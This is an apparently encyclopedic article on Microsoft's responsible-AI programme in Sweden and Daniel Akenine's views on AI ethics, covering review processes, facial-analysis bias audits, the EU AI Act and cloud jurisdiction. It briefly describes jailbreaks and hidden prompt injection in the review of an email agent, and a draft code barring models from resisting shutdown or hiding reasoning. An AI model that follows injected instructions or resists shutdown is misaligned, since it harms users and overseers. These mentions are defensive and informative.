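# Daniel Akenine on responsible AI and Microsoft's approach in Sweden

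## Who Daniel Akenine is, and what Microsoft's principles say

Daniel Akenine (born 1974) is a Swedish technologist and author. Microsoft made him its National Technology Officer in Sweden in 2008. A National Technology Officer is the company's senior technology spokesperson in a country and deals with government, industry and the public. Akenine also writes and lectures on how artificial intelligence affects society, so he discusses the ethics of a technology his employer sells. Microsoft has its own programme, called Responsible AI, with six principles, an internal rulebook and a system of reviews. The company's written guidance for its engineers is separate from what Akenine has told Swedish audiences.

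### Career and public roles

Akenine studied engineering physics at Lund University, along with economics and law. He then joined a research group at Karolinska Institutet, the medical university in Stockholm, where he modelled the brain mathematically. Later, at the Royal Institute of Technology, he built one of the first services that let people use the internet anonymously. A Canadian company bought the service.

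He devised SecureLog at the Nasdaq stock exchange. It is a cryptographic method that protects digital logs from tampering, so that someone can later prove what a record contained and when. Financial firms are its main users. The US document, from March 2006, is a published patent application, and DatacenterDynamics' undated profile, *Daniel Akenine*, credits him with patent applications in Europe and the United States, though some accounts of his career call the method patented.

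He has held public roles alongside his Microsoft job. He co-founded the Swedish association of IT architects in 2007 and later chaired it, and he joined the expert group on cloud standards at ISO, the international standards body. In 2019 the minister for digital development appointed him to the government's digitalisation council. He served there until 2023 while working for Microsoft, an overlap that bears on his independence. The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences elected him a fellow in 2023. He also co-founded addAI, an initiative on AI and society, and has written a thriller and two books on humans and AI.

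He appears to still hold the Microsoft post. There is no known announcement of his departure or a successor, but also no dated confirmation from autumn 2026 that he remains in the role.

### The six principles and their origin

Akenine had been in the job for about nine years when Microsoft began to organise its work on AI ethics. According to Microsoft, it set up the Aether Committee in 2017, and this group of researchers, engineers and policy experts helped draft the principles it adopted in 2018. The Office of Responsible AI followed and took over several of the committee's tasks, including the review of sensitive uses. Natasha Crampton, previously the committee's chief counsel, came to lead the office, which is separate from the ethics and society team that Microsoft closed in 2023. No known source mentions Akenine helping to write the principles.

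The Office and the Aether experts also wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns each principle into goals and requirements for product teams. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) dates the first version of the Standard to 2019 and the second to 2022. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and rewrote the whole Standard in 2025 and 2026.

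The table below shows the current wording of the principles, from Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, next to the goals of the second version. The goals come from Andolf's *Responsible AI*, an undated Microsoft slide deck hosted by Karolinska Institutet.

| Principle | What Microsoft asks for | Goals in version 2 of the Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | AI systems should treat all people fairly | Quality of service; allocation of resources and opportunities; fewer outputs that stereotype, demean or erase people |
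| Reliability and safety | They should perform reliably and safely, including in unplanned conditions | Guidance on reliability and safety; handling of failures; ongoing monitoring, feedback and evaluation |
| Privacy and security | They should be secure and respect privacy | Compliance with the company's privacy standard and security policy |
| Inclusiveness | They should empower everyone, whatever their background | Compliance with accessibility standards |
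| Transparency | They should be understandable | Intelligibility for decision-making; communication to stakeholders; disclosure that a person is dealing with AI |
| Accountability | People should be accountable for them | Impact assessment; oversight of significant adverse impacts; fitness for purpose; data governance; human oversight and control |

The goals are spread unevenly across the six principles. Inclusiveness, perhaps the broadest of them, has one goal, compliance with accessibility standards. Accountability has five, which include much of the review process. This fits the importance Microsoft gives accountability, which it called "the bedrock for everything else" when looking back on the adoption of the principles.

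Transparency is harder to define because Microsoft's wording varies. On its public page, Microsoft asks that systems be understandable. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* (March 2026), an account of internal practice, describes the principle more narrowly, as people correctly understanding what a system is capable of. Someone refused a loan may know what a bank's credit-scoring system can do and still have no idea why it gave the result it did. The goal of intelligibility for decision-making comes closer to covering that kind of explanation, though the slides give only its title.

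### From principle to product

Andolf's slides divide the Standard into four levels. Principles are lasting values, goals are outcomes the company wants to secure, requirements are steps teams must take to secure them, and tools help teams take those steps. The most important tool is the impact assessment, in which a team describes the system, its intended uses, where and in which languages it will run, the people it may affect, its data, and the harm that failure or misuse could do. The team then lists preliminary remedies and works out which of the Standard's goals apply. The form ends with a sign-off.

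Microsoft describes how this works inside Microsoft Digital, its IT organisation, which had more than 80 AI projects under way. During the design phase, engineers register the system in an internal portal and name a "champion", a colleague trained in the rules who will review the project. The requirements that follow depend on the engineers' answers, such as whether the tool is for outside customers or staff. Before launch, the team must complete a release assessment that documents its data, the potential harms and the remedies. Specialists from the Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other teams examine projects that involve generative AI or a sensitive use.

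A use counts as sensitive if someone can foresee, from use or misuse, any of three consequences:

- a serious effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system ranks patients for access to care;
- significant physical or psychological injury;
- a restriction of human rights, as when cameras with image recognition in public places could deter people from assembling.

Microsoft counts more than 1,900 such cases since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases concerned AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some autonomy) or related kinds of automation, and nearly 30% were solutions built for particular customers. Over the same twelve months, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for pre-release review. These figures measure the amount of review work, not how often a review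 stopped or changed a product.

Microsoft describes in some detail how it reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars on a user's instructions. Cowork counted as a sensitive use because it can act on a user's behalf. The reviewers were worried about jailbreaks (prompts that get round a system's safeguards), instructions that an attacker hides in outside content, harmful output and inaccuracy. In response, the developers made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or alters anything, unless the user has already given permission in the original request. They also restricted it to data that the user could already open, made it refuse to assess individual employees, and labelled its output as AI-assisted. These measures visibly reflect the principles of accountability, fairness and transparency, but there is less evidence that they work. Microsoft reports that tests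 showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but it gives no figure and doesn't say what the comparison was.

The Responsible AI Council sits above the champions and the division leaders, and its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council and hold oversight meetings every quarter. The programme's leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board. This is self-regulation, since the company both writes and enforces the rules. Outsiders' role is to test systems and give feedback. Over the year Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in AI risk, and with eight firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the American and British government institutes for AI security.

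The rewritten Standard keeps the six principles but changes the structure beneath them. It has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter for applications from other companies that Microsoft uses. The Developer Chapter separates models, the platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Each layer has core requirements that always apply and further requirements for particular scenarios, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft says this structure makes updates faster because it can revise a scenario without reopening the entire Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new text, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. Andolf's list of goals therefore shows how Microsoft taught the Standard before the rewrite and is not a reliable guide to the present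 requirements.

### The draft code for Microsoft's own models

On 1 September, two weeks after Microsoft published the 2026 report, Microsoft AI, the division behind the company's in-house "MAI" models, opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for them with *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The word "humanist" comes from Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, where it describes very advanced AI that works in the service of people and stays within limits, as opposed to an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy.

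The code adds rules for how a model itself may behave. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the models must not resist being shut down or hide their reasoning. The Standard instead covers what employees must assess and document when they build or deploy a system. The code reflects an existing concern at Microsoft that people could lose control of AI models. Early in 2026, the company had already revised its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy for its most capable models, to explain how it tracks that risk.

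The code was a draft out for consultation when it appeared, so it replaced nothing. Its purpose differs from the Standard's, which suggests that it would exist alongside the Standard. The code is easy to confuse with the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which sets Microsoft's requirements for its customers and replaced several earlier customer codes.

Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, a post on a training firm's blog, that the new code applies to Microsoft's own models but not to those the company only hosts. The title of the consultation supports that reading. The distinction could matter a good deal to a Swedish authority or company, because Microsoft's applications may run on other developers' models. The Standard would then still cover the application, but the code would not cover the model inside it.

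### How the approach reached Sweden

Microsoft Sweden launched its Responsible AI Innovation Center in May 2024. In *Microsoft launches center for responsible AI innovation in Sweden*, Thomas Floberg, then vice president of Microsoft Sweden, calls it a concept that gives customers access to a network of partners. The ten initial partners were Active Solution, Atea, Avanade, EY, Exobe, KPMG, Nexer, PwC, Sogeti/Capgemini and Solita, all consulting or technology firms. They offer strategic advice, technical support and training, and customers can reach them directly or through their usual Microsoft contact.

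Floberg's announcement is mostly about adoption. The aims are to help Swedish organisations introduce AI "in a responsible and efficient way" and to strengthen their competitiveness. Floberg does not list any of the six principles or describe a review that a customer's project would have to pass. On this evidence, the centre is a sales and support channel with a responsibility theme, though the partners may well apply Microsoft's methods in their own work. Floberg does not mention Akenine, and no known source connects him to the centre.

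The principles are much easier to find in Andolf's slides. The slides are undated, but they link to a Microsoft post from late July 2023, so they cannot be older than that. After the Standard and the impact assessment, Andolf covers generative AI and how work is divided between the organisation that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the one that puts it to use (the deployer). The platform comes with content filters that the deployer can adjust. By default, they block material of medium and high severity and allow low-severity material. The deployer then writes standing instructions for its own application, tests the results for possible harms, and repeats the process.

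The deck includes a general example of such instructions. The system must rely on facts from its search results and refuse jokes that could hurt a group of people. If a user asks for its rules, it must decline because they are confidential. Keeping them secret has a practical purpose, since anyone who knows the instructions can more easily get round them. But it also shows a limit to transparency as the deck teaches it, because people are supposed to understand an AI system but cannot see the instructions behind its answers.

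## Fairness, transparency and accountability in Akenine's account

Akenine's fullest known statement on AI ethics is two slides in *AI, kvantdatorer och teknikförstärkta människor* ("AI, quantum computers and technologically enhanced humans"), a presentation for Energiforsk, the Swedish energy research body. The slides describe a dystopian and a utopian scenario in four points each. The presentation is undated, but Akenine lists his seat on the government's digitalisation council, so it probably dates from between 2019 and 2023. The rest of it covers technology more broadly, including self-driving cars, brain implants and gene technology that might double the human lifespan. There is no known transcript of the talk.

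The table pairs his warnings with his hopes, both translated, and adds the closest of Microsoft's six principles for each pair. He does not mention those principles in the slides, so the matching is an interpretation.

| Dystopian scenario | Utopian scenario | Nearest Microsoft principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. We use AI to maximise profit and productivity and ignore the consequences, such as new divides in society or harm to people's privacy | 1. We use AI to maximise people's freedom and give us more time for things we want to do but never get round to | Privacy and security, for part of the warning; none for the hope |
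| 2. Unsuitable data makes AI reflect or reinforce inequalities, and services work better or worse for some groups | 2. AI does not discriminate by gender, class, sexual orientation, age, religion or ethnicity | Fairness |
| 3. Armies use cheap AI systems to maximise deaths, and the threshold for using them in conflicts falls | None | None |
| 4. AI is a black box: nobody can explain or question its results, or hold anyone responsible for the consequences | 3. We can understand how algorithms make decisions, and in which cases they struggle to decide correctly. 4. Everyone has a clear responsibility for the results of the algorithms they build, from developer to user | Transparency; accountability |

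Akenine lists four warnings and four hopes. The black-box warning corresponds to two of the hopes, and the warning about weapons corresponds to none. He expresses no hope for a treaty, a ban, human control over targeting or anything similar.

Microsoft's principles don't fill that gap. A weapon that reliably hits its target could satisfy the demand for reliability. The company's review of sensitive uses would probably cover many military systems, but it wouldn't necessarily ban them. Akenine's first two points also go beyond the principles, because they concern what society wants AI for, while the principles mostly concern how a system should work. Microsoft's principle of inclusiveness, however, covers accessibility, while Akenine's list of grounds for discrimination omits disability.

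### His essays and talks

His other known contributions add little detail. Akenine and Stier (2018) collected essays by lawyers, architects, sociologists, technologists, researchers and futurists in *Manniskor och AI* ("Humans and AI"). The sequel, by Akenine, Stier and colleagues, appeared five years later. According to the publisher's description, it discusses whether people have learned to control the development of AI and whether your next boss might be an algorithm. Its nine listed authors include Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg and Nicklas Berild Lundblad. The description covers the whole book, and no statement from Akenine's own essay in either volume was found, so the available material on these books doesn't establish his views on fairness or accountability.

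The same problem applies to his talk of 25 January 2023. The summary in Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech talk* (2023) lists the questions he explored, including whether there are moral considerations and whether we want the future we are inventing, but not his answers.

On 27 June, apparently in 2023, Akenine joined a panel that the consulting firm PwC arranged during Almedalen Week, Sweden's annual political gathering. The year is an inference from a remark that the EU might adopt its AI Act at the turn of the year. Digital Futures' *AI has great potential* opens with a call for a solid legal, ethical and moral foundation for AI, but does not attribute it to Akenine. His only reported point was a practical one, that many organisations know well what they need to improve but lack the insight to see how AI could help. Evelina Anttila of the investment firm Wellstreet welcomed the AI Act,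 and Anna Kiefer of the research centre Digital Futures stressed regulation in medicine.

### Fairness: three different demands

This account therefore relies mainly on the slides, which combine fairness demands that can conflict. Equal treatment means a system applies the same rules to everyone and does not count someone's group against them. Equal error rates mean it makes mistakes equally often for each group. Equal outcomes mean each group receives the benefit, such as a loan or a job interview, at the same rate.

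A made-up example shows how equal approval rates can conflict with equal error rates. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in group A would repay it but only 50 in group B. In both groups, the bank's system approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, so it is equally accurate for each. It approves 74 people in group A and 50 in group B. To approve 74 in group B as well, the bank would have to lend to at least 24 people who would not repay, which is nearly half of such applicants in that group, compared with 10% in group A.

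Akenine's hope that AI will not discriminate reads most naturally as a demand for equal treatment. His warning about services that work better or worse for some groups is about error rates, and his worry about reinforcing inequalities is closer to a concern about outcomes. He does not say which should take priority when they conflict. He had little room to address this in two slides, but a bank or public authority would have to choose between them.

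Microsoft's own face analysis is a good test of the difference. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, audited three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled faces as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and together covered a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist made the final classification of skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

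| Group | Faces (approximate) | Microsoft error | IBM error | Face++ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| All | 1,270 | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates appear to be the share of each group that the software misclassified. Their paper, however, defines error as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of faces given a label, such as "female", for which that label was wrong. On the first reading, about 56 of the roughly 80 mistakes Microsoft's service made, or 70%, involved darker-skinned women. This agrees with the researchers' statement that darker-skinned women made up between 61.0% and 72.4% of the errors. The distinction matters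 because another row in their results, labelled "true positive rate", would make darker-skinned men the group that Microsoft's service served worst.

Microsoft's service passed a narrow test of equal treatment, since customers sent every face through the same software, but it clearly failed on equal error rates. Poor photographs cannot fully explain the gap, because the service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else in the South African pictures, which were of high and consistent quality. The researchers suspected that skin colour might not be the whole cause either, because the training data may have contained too few of the facial shapes and styles associated with darker skin. Equal outcomes have no clear meaning here until someone uses the label to make a decision.

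A Swedish buyer who tested the software only on Swedish faces and looked only at the average error could easily have missed the problem. Sweden supplied 349 of the parliamentarians, more than a quarter, but 95.1% of them had lighter skin and only about seven were darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's error rates for each group had held in Sweden, the software would have misclassified about five Swedish politicians, an overall error of just over 1%.

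Microsoft responded in June 2018. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*, the company expanded its training data and said it had cut errors for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) also found a large improvement when they independently retested the services on the same parliamentarians in August 2018. *Actionable Auditing* reports that the gap between Microsoft's best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.52, while IBM's was still 16.71 points.

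The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and the service from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.50%. This suggests that public naming pushed Microsoft, IBM and Face++ to act, although there were no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos to compare. Good results on these photographs do not guarantee good results elsewhere. The researchers had not shared the picture set, but the original paper contained enough information to rebuild it, so a company could have tuned its product to the test. Identifying a person is also a different task from guessing their gender. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 algorithms that check whether two pictures show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common, depending on the algorithm, for Asian and African American faces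 than for white ones.

Microsoft later stopped offering the gender label, along with features that were supposed to infer emotion, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the company announced that these would be unavailable to new customers from 21 June 2022 and that existing customers would lose access by 30 June 2023. Microsoft kept the capabilities for controlled accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

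Its stated reasons went beyond accuracy. Experts disagree about what emotions are, facial expressions do not reveal them consistently across regions and groups, and customers could use such labels to stereotype people or deny them services. By then, the measured gap in the gender feature's error rates had been small for almost four years. A company can therefore decide not to sell a product even when its error rates are nearly equal. Akenine's fairness points do not cover that decision, though his warning about ignoring consequences comes closer.

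### Transparency: disclosure, limits and explanations

Transparency also covers several demands. An organisation can disclose that it uses AI, document where a system works well or badly, or explain why the system gave one person a particular result. Akenine hopes people will know in which cases algorithms struggle, which calls for documented limits. He also hopes people can understand how algorithms decide, and he warns of results that nobody can explain or question. Both points call for explanations. In the slides, he does not ask that people know they are dealing with AI, although Microsoft's goals include such disclosure.

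Disclosure is the easiest of these to deliver, and EU law now requires it in many cases. Since 2 August 2026, it must be clear to users when they are interacting with a chatbot, according to Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline*.

Documentation takes more work because someone has to test the system on the right people. When Buolamwini and Gebru examined Microsoft's face service in 2017, Microsoft warned in its documentation that the results "may not always be 100% precise". This was true but nearly useless to customers, who could not learn from it that the errors fell mainly on darker-skinned women. None of the three companies in their study published results on existing tests of gender classification. By 2022 Microsoft offered customers tools to measure the fairness of its face verification on their own data. It also advised them to have people review the results and to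 support anyone who thinks a result is wrong. This is much closer to what Akenine asks for, though customers still have to do part of the testing.

Explaining a single result is the hardest part of transparency. With a simple credit-scoring formula, a lender can see which factor pushed an applicant below the limit. A language model, the kind of system behind most current chatbots, calculates its answer piece by piece using billions of numerical settings that no person wrote as rules. It can produce a reason on request, but it generates that reason in the same way as the answer, so the reason may not match how it reached the answer. Researchers can trace some of the calculations inside these models, but this does not yet give ordinary users a complete explanation of an answer that they can check.

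Current language models meet Akenine's hope only in part. Developers can test where a model tends to fail and publish the results. They can also make a chatbot show the passage on which it based an answer, so readers can compare the two, even if nobody can say exactly why the model chose that passage. People can question a result without understanding the model, if someone has the authority to review the case and change the decision. Such a review may help a person who received a wrong answer more than an explanation of the mathematics would.

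### Accountability: who answers for a wrong reply?

Someone must then have that authority, and Akenine hopes that everyone "from developer to user" has a clear responsibility. The Swedish word for user, *användare*, can mean the organisation that uses a system or the person at the keyboard. The difference matters in a case Microsoft itself has promoted.

Region Västerbotten, the health authority for part of northern Sweden, has a chatbot called Digge that answers staff questions about holiday, pay and some IT problems. In an undated promotional supplement from Microsoft, evidently from 2024, the region's chief digital officer, Erik Vallgren, says that subject experts used to write Digge's content and had full control over it. After the region upgraded Digge with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for building applications on OpenAI's models, the experts moved towards testing and quality control.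 "We cannot guarantee that it will be 100% correct," Vallgren says, adding that the system brings many benefits but needs managing. Staff report errors to a central team, which adjusts the product.

The supplement also reports that the region's data-driven applications have together freed more than 400,000 working hours. It gives no error rate for Digge and does not discuss who is responsible when an answer causes harm.

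Suppose Digge tells a nurse that she can save more days of holiday than the rules allow, and she plans a long trip based on that. Microsoft supplied the service Digge runs on and should be held responsible if that service does not work as promised. But Microsoft did not write the region's holiday rules or decide that a chatbot should explain them. The nurse could have checked with a manager, but the region gave her Digge so that she would not have to. The region chose the technology, controls the content, employs the nurse and can correct the mistake, so it is the natural party to answer to her, even if it may then have a claim against Microsoft.

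Some public employers put more emphasis on the individual. The staff guideline of Söderköpings kommun (2025), a municipality in south-east Sweden, makes employees responsible for what they enter into an AI system and how they use the result. This is reasonable for an official who asks a chatbot to draft a letter and can read it before sending it, but it would work badly for the nurse, who is asking her employer about her own terms of employment. "Everyone is responsible" helps her only if the region has also decided who must correct mistakes. Akenine says the responsibility should be clear, but he doesn't describe how to divide it.

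The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers, although it does not settle who should compensate the nurse. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in its work. The deployer is therefore Region Västerbotten, not the nurse, and the region may well be Digge's provider too if it had the chatbot built for its own use and under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the rules apply to any provider that places a system on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU.

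The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess whether someone can have credit. Providers must manage risks, check their data, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, and show before release that it meets the requirements. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. This division of duties matches "from developer to user" fairly well, if the user is an organisation.

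Those duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, legislators did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now as follows.

| Duty | Who must meet it | Applies from |
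|---|---|---|
| Support staff's knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Make clear that a person is dealing with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it | Providers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
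| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Digge probably falls outside the high-risk group as long as it only answers questions and does not decide anything about employees. The region must still support its staff's knowledge of AI, though under the new wording it need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Whoever counts as Digge's provider must make sure staff know they are talking to a machine, but none of these rules requires Digge's answers about holiday to be correct.

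Supervision is also divided. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and its AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other deployers. Digge is a chatbot that the region runs on OpenAI's model, so a Swedish authority would probably handle a complaint about the chatbot, while the Commission would handle a fault in the model.

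In the same Microsoft supplement, Akenine says he expects the next systems to include agents that could choose sights in Paris to suit a traveller, book and pay for tickets, and arrange the hotel and flights. He expects government agencies, healthcare, the police and industry to use such systems for more complex tasks, and calls this "the next really big productivity gain". An agent that misunderstands its instructions could spend money or alter a record before anyone has read its answer, so it becomes more urgent to decide in advance who must correct such mistakes. His remarks in the supplement cover productivity and energy use but not responsibility.

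## Akenine's position and Microsoft's interests in Sweden

Akenine made his remarks about agents as an employee of Microsoft, which sells them. He therefore has a conflict of interest, because people rely on his judgement about something in which his employer has a financial stake. Having a conflict of interest does not imply a bad motive. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has one even if the ruling would have been fair. No known evidence suggests that Akenine acted in bad faith by knowingly letting Microsoft's interests decide what he told the public.

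Microsoft has a considerable stake in Sweden's use of AI. In the 2024 supplement that carried Akenine's remarks, the company advertises a two-year investment of SEK 33.7 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure, along with AI training for 250,000 people in Sweden. If Akenine convinces his listeners that Sweden should use more AI, some of them will buy it from Microsoft, even if he never mentions a product. His choice of topics can matter too. The Stockholm School of Economics' summary of his January 2023 talk lists no questions about who owns or supplies the technology, though he may have covered more than the summary includes.

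### The council seat

The conflict was sharpest during his years on the government's digitalisation council, because he advised ministers there. The Swedish Ministry of Finance's 2023 decision to extend the council's work, *Fortsatt arbete för Digitaliseringsrådet*, gives the council an advisory role and has the responsible minister chair it and appoint its members. The decision contains no rule on members declaring interests or leaving the room when a discussion affects their employer. No such rule is known from Akenine's time either. Members may have handled the matter informally or under general Swedish rules on disqualification.

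Industry seats are normal on this council. The members appointed in 2023 included representatives of Google and Ericsson, according to the Stockholm School of Economics. TechSverige's *Åsa Zetterberg in the Government's Digitization Council* (2023) also lists the trade association's director and a head of public policy for cloud services. A government that wants advice on technology has good reason to ask people who build it, so Akenine's seat was not a special favour to Microsoft, though he and these other members all have the same kind of conflict of interest.

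In Akenine's case, Microsoft was arguing with the same government about who should run public IT systems. An official inquiry into outsourcing these systems held that an authority discloses confidential information whenever it gives that information to an outside supplier, even in encrypted form. Microsoft (2021) argued in its response that the test should depend on how likely disclosure was in the individual case, and that encrypted information should not count as disclosed.

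The following year, Microsoft (2022) criticised a plan for four state agencies to supply IT services to others. It warned that custom-made state systems would be expensive to leave, and that the agencies would sell services without competition. By its figures, a security budget of 100 million kronor a year for the shared state services would be at most a thousandth of what the leading commercial platforms invest in cybersecurity.

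Both responses went to the Ministry of Infrastructure, which also appears to have handled the council, judging by the reference numbers of decisions about it. Neither response mentions Akenine, and there is no evidence that he raised the same points as a council member. A written recusal rule would have protected him as well as the public, because without one he cannot easily show that he stayed out of such discussions.

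Akenine has openly argued Microsoft's commercial case elsewhere. In an undated article, Upphandling24, a Swedish outlet on public procurement, reports that Microsoft declined to bid when the state bought cloud-based office software, and that three of the four winning bids relied on Google's product. Akenine said the tender did not reflect what the market demands of cloud services and would be a step back for most of Microsoft's customers. He gave reasons a buyer could check, including that the tender ruled out using investments already made. Readers of that article knew they were hearing from a supplier, which an audience at an ethics lecture may think less about.

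Akenine discloses his connection to Microsoft. The opening slide of his Energiforsk presentation lists his Microsoft post first and his council seat second, so the audience can take both into account. His dystopian scenario opens with a warning about profit, which would be an awkward start for someone who only wants to sell AI, though he says "we" chase the profit and names no company. His 2023 book also has authors from outside Microsoft. Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg is a law professor at Stockholm University. Nicklas Berild Lundblad has worked on public policy for Google, which makes Lundblad independent of Microsoft but not of the industry.

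### What he said in settings tied to Microsoft

After Microsoft held a conference in Sweden called "AI in the National Interest", Berg Gorgén, a consultant at the firm New Republic, asked Akenine about it in *Opportunities are everywhere*. Akenine was pleased that companies, public bodies and politicians had met and that many now took AI seriously. Asked what a Swedish "AI miracle" would require, he said that start-ups need capital, data and expertise, that large companies need internal control and governance of AI, and that the public sector may have to work out how to fund shared systems. He added that Sweden is traditionally decentralised, which is perhaps not ideal for innovation and AI, "where more centralised control may be needed".

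A large supplier could profit from central control, since one national contract is easier to win than hundreds of municipal ones. But centralisation does not always suit Microsoft. The plan it criticised in 2022 was also a form of centralisation, with the state as supplier. Akenine did not say who should control what, so his remark is too vague to count as lobbying for either arrangement. He also did not say how central control would affect accountability, for example whether a municipality could still refuse a system that the state had chosen.

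The text of the 2024 supplement does not identify who paid for it. It was most likely Microsoft, since nearly all of the text concerns the company's customers, staff and products, and suggested prompts for its assistant Copilot appear between the articles. Akenine concedes in the supplement that AI systems use a great deal of energy. He says development is moving towards less advanced systems that need much less energy and are still good enough, but he gives no figures. He also speaks of a productivity gain. A short summary next to the article, apparently generated by Copilot like the others in the supplement, contains the stronger claim that agents "will revolutionize workflows".

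Only descriptions of two podcast episodes are available. AI-podden describes its episode as a conversation about new AI features in Microsoft's products, including a tool that summarises meetings and another that helps sales staff. The consulting firm HiQ says its episode, *AI, Resilience, and the Next Phase of Digitalization*, discusses what happens when infrastructure comes under strain and why Sweden risks falling behind unless it takes AI more seriously. The wording is HiQ's, but the concern resembles what Akenine told Berg Gorgén.

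Akenine is not known to have answered a direct question about Microsoft's power, profits or access to customers' data, either in these settings or in the Swedish press.

### How US law reaches data in Sweden

Swedish authorities have argued for years about whether they can safely use American cloud services. AI has made the question more important, because an authority that uses Copilot or a similar tool usually runs it in the supplier's cloud.

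The CLOUD Act, the law at the centre of the argument, grew out of a case against Microsoft. The US Department of Justice demanded a person's emails from a server in Ireland, and the company refused, arguing that American law did not extend to data stored abroad. Microsoft recalls in *The CLOUD Act is an important step forward* (2018) that it argued the case before the Supreme Court that February, more than four years after its first challenge. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March, before the court ruled. Microsoft welcomed the law, having said all along that it wanted new legislation and international agreements.

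Försäkringskassan's *Molntjänster i samhällsbärande verksamhet* (2019), a white paper from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, explains how the act works. A US authority obtains a warrant or another legal order against a provider under American jurisdiction. The provider must then preserve or hand over data that it controls, and it makes no difference whether the server is in Virginia or in Sweden. The act gives the provider a specific right to object in court if three conditions hold:

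- the person concerned is not a "United States person", such as a citizen, and does not live in the country;
- handing over the data risks breaking another state's law;
- that state has an agreement with the United States under the act.

The court then weighs the interests of both states, the penalties the provider could face and the person's links to the United States. Sweden had no such agreement in 2019. Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act*, an undated explanation for customers, lists finished agreements only with Britain and Australia, and says talks with the European Commission began in 2019. Microsoft says a provider can challenge demands that conflict with foreign law, but Försäkringskassan found it unclear how far that right goes for a country without an agreement.

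The agency had two objections. The first was that Swedish and EU rules prevented authorities from putting confidential or personal data in some public cloud services if the provider fell under a law of this kind. It mentioned China and India as well as the United States. The second was about suitability, which the agency thought the Swedish debate had largely ignored. It questioned whether an authority should give a private company or another country control over functions that society depends on, even if the legal problem were solved. The agency also worried about vetting a supplier's staff and assessing risks accurately. It accepted that cloud services often offered good technical security at a reasonable price, but decided not to let companies under such laws run its critical systems.

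In *Memorandum The Cloud Act*, published by the American Chamber of Commerce in Sweden, lawyers called an earlier warning from eSam, a cooperation body for Swedish authorities, "too general and sweeping" and wanted a case-by-case analysis. The chamber has an interest in that conclusion, but the Social Insurance Agency is not neutral either. It now coordinates the state's shared IT services and supplies some of them, so it offers an alternative to the companies it warned against.

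Refusing the services also has drawbacks. In the Microsoft supplement, Louise Callenberg of Bättre delat, a data-sharing network that Microsoft sponsors, says the four main makers of connected pacemakers process data in American clouds, which several senior lawyers at Swedish regions consider illegal. She asks whether it is ethical not to use technology that can save lives. The question is fair, but the technology's ability to save lives does not mean the data must be in a cloud under US jurisdiction.

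### Akenine on trust in the cloud

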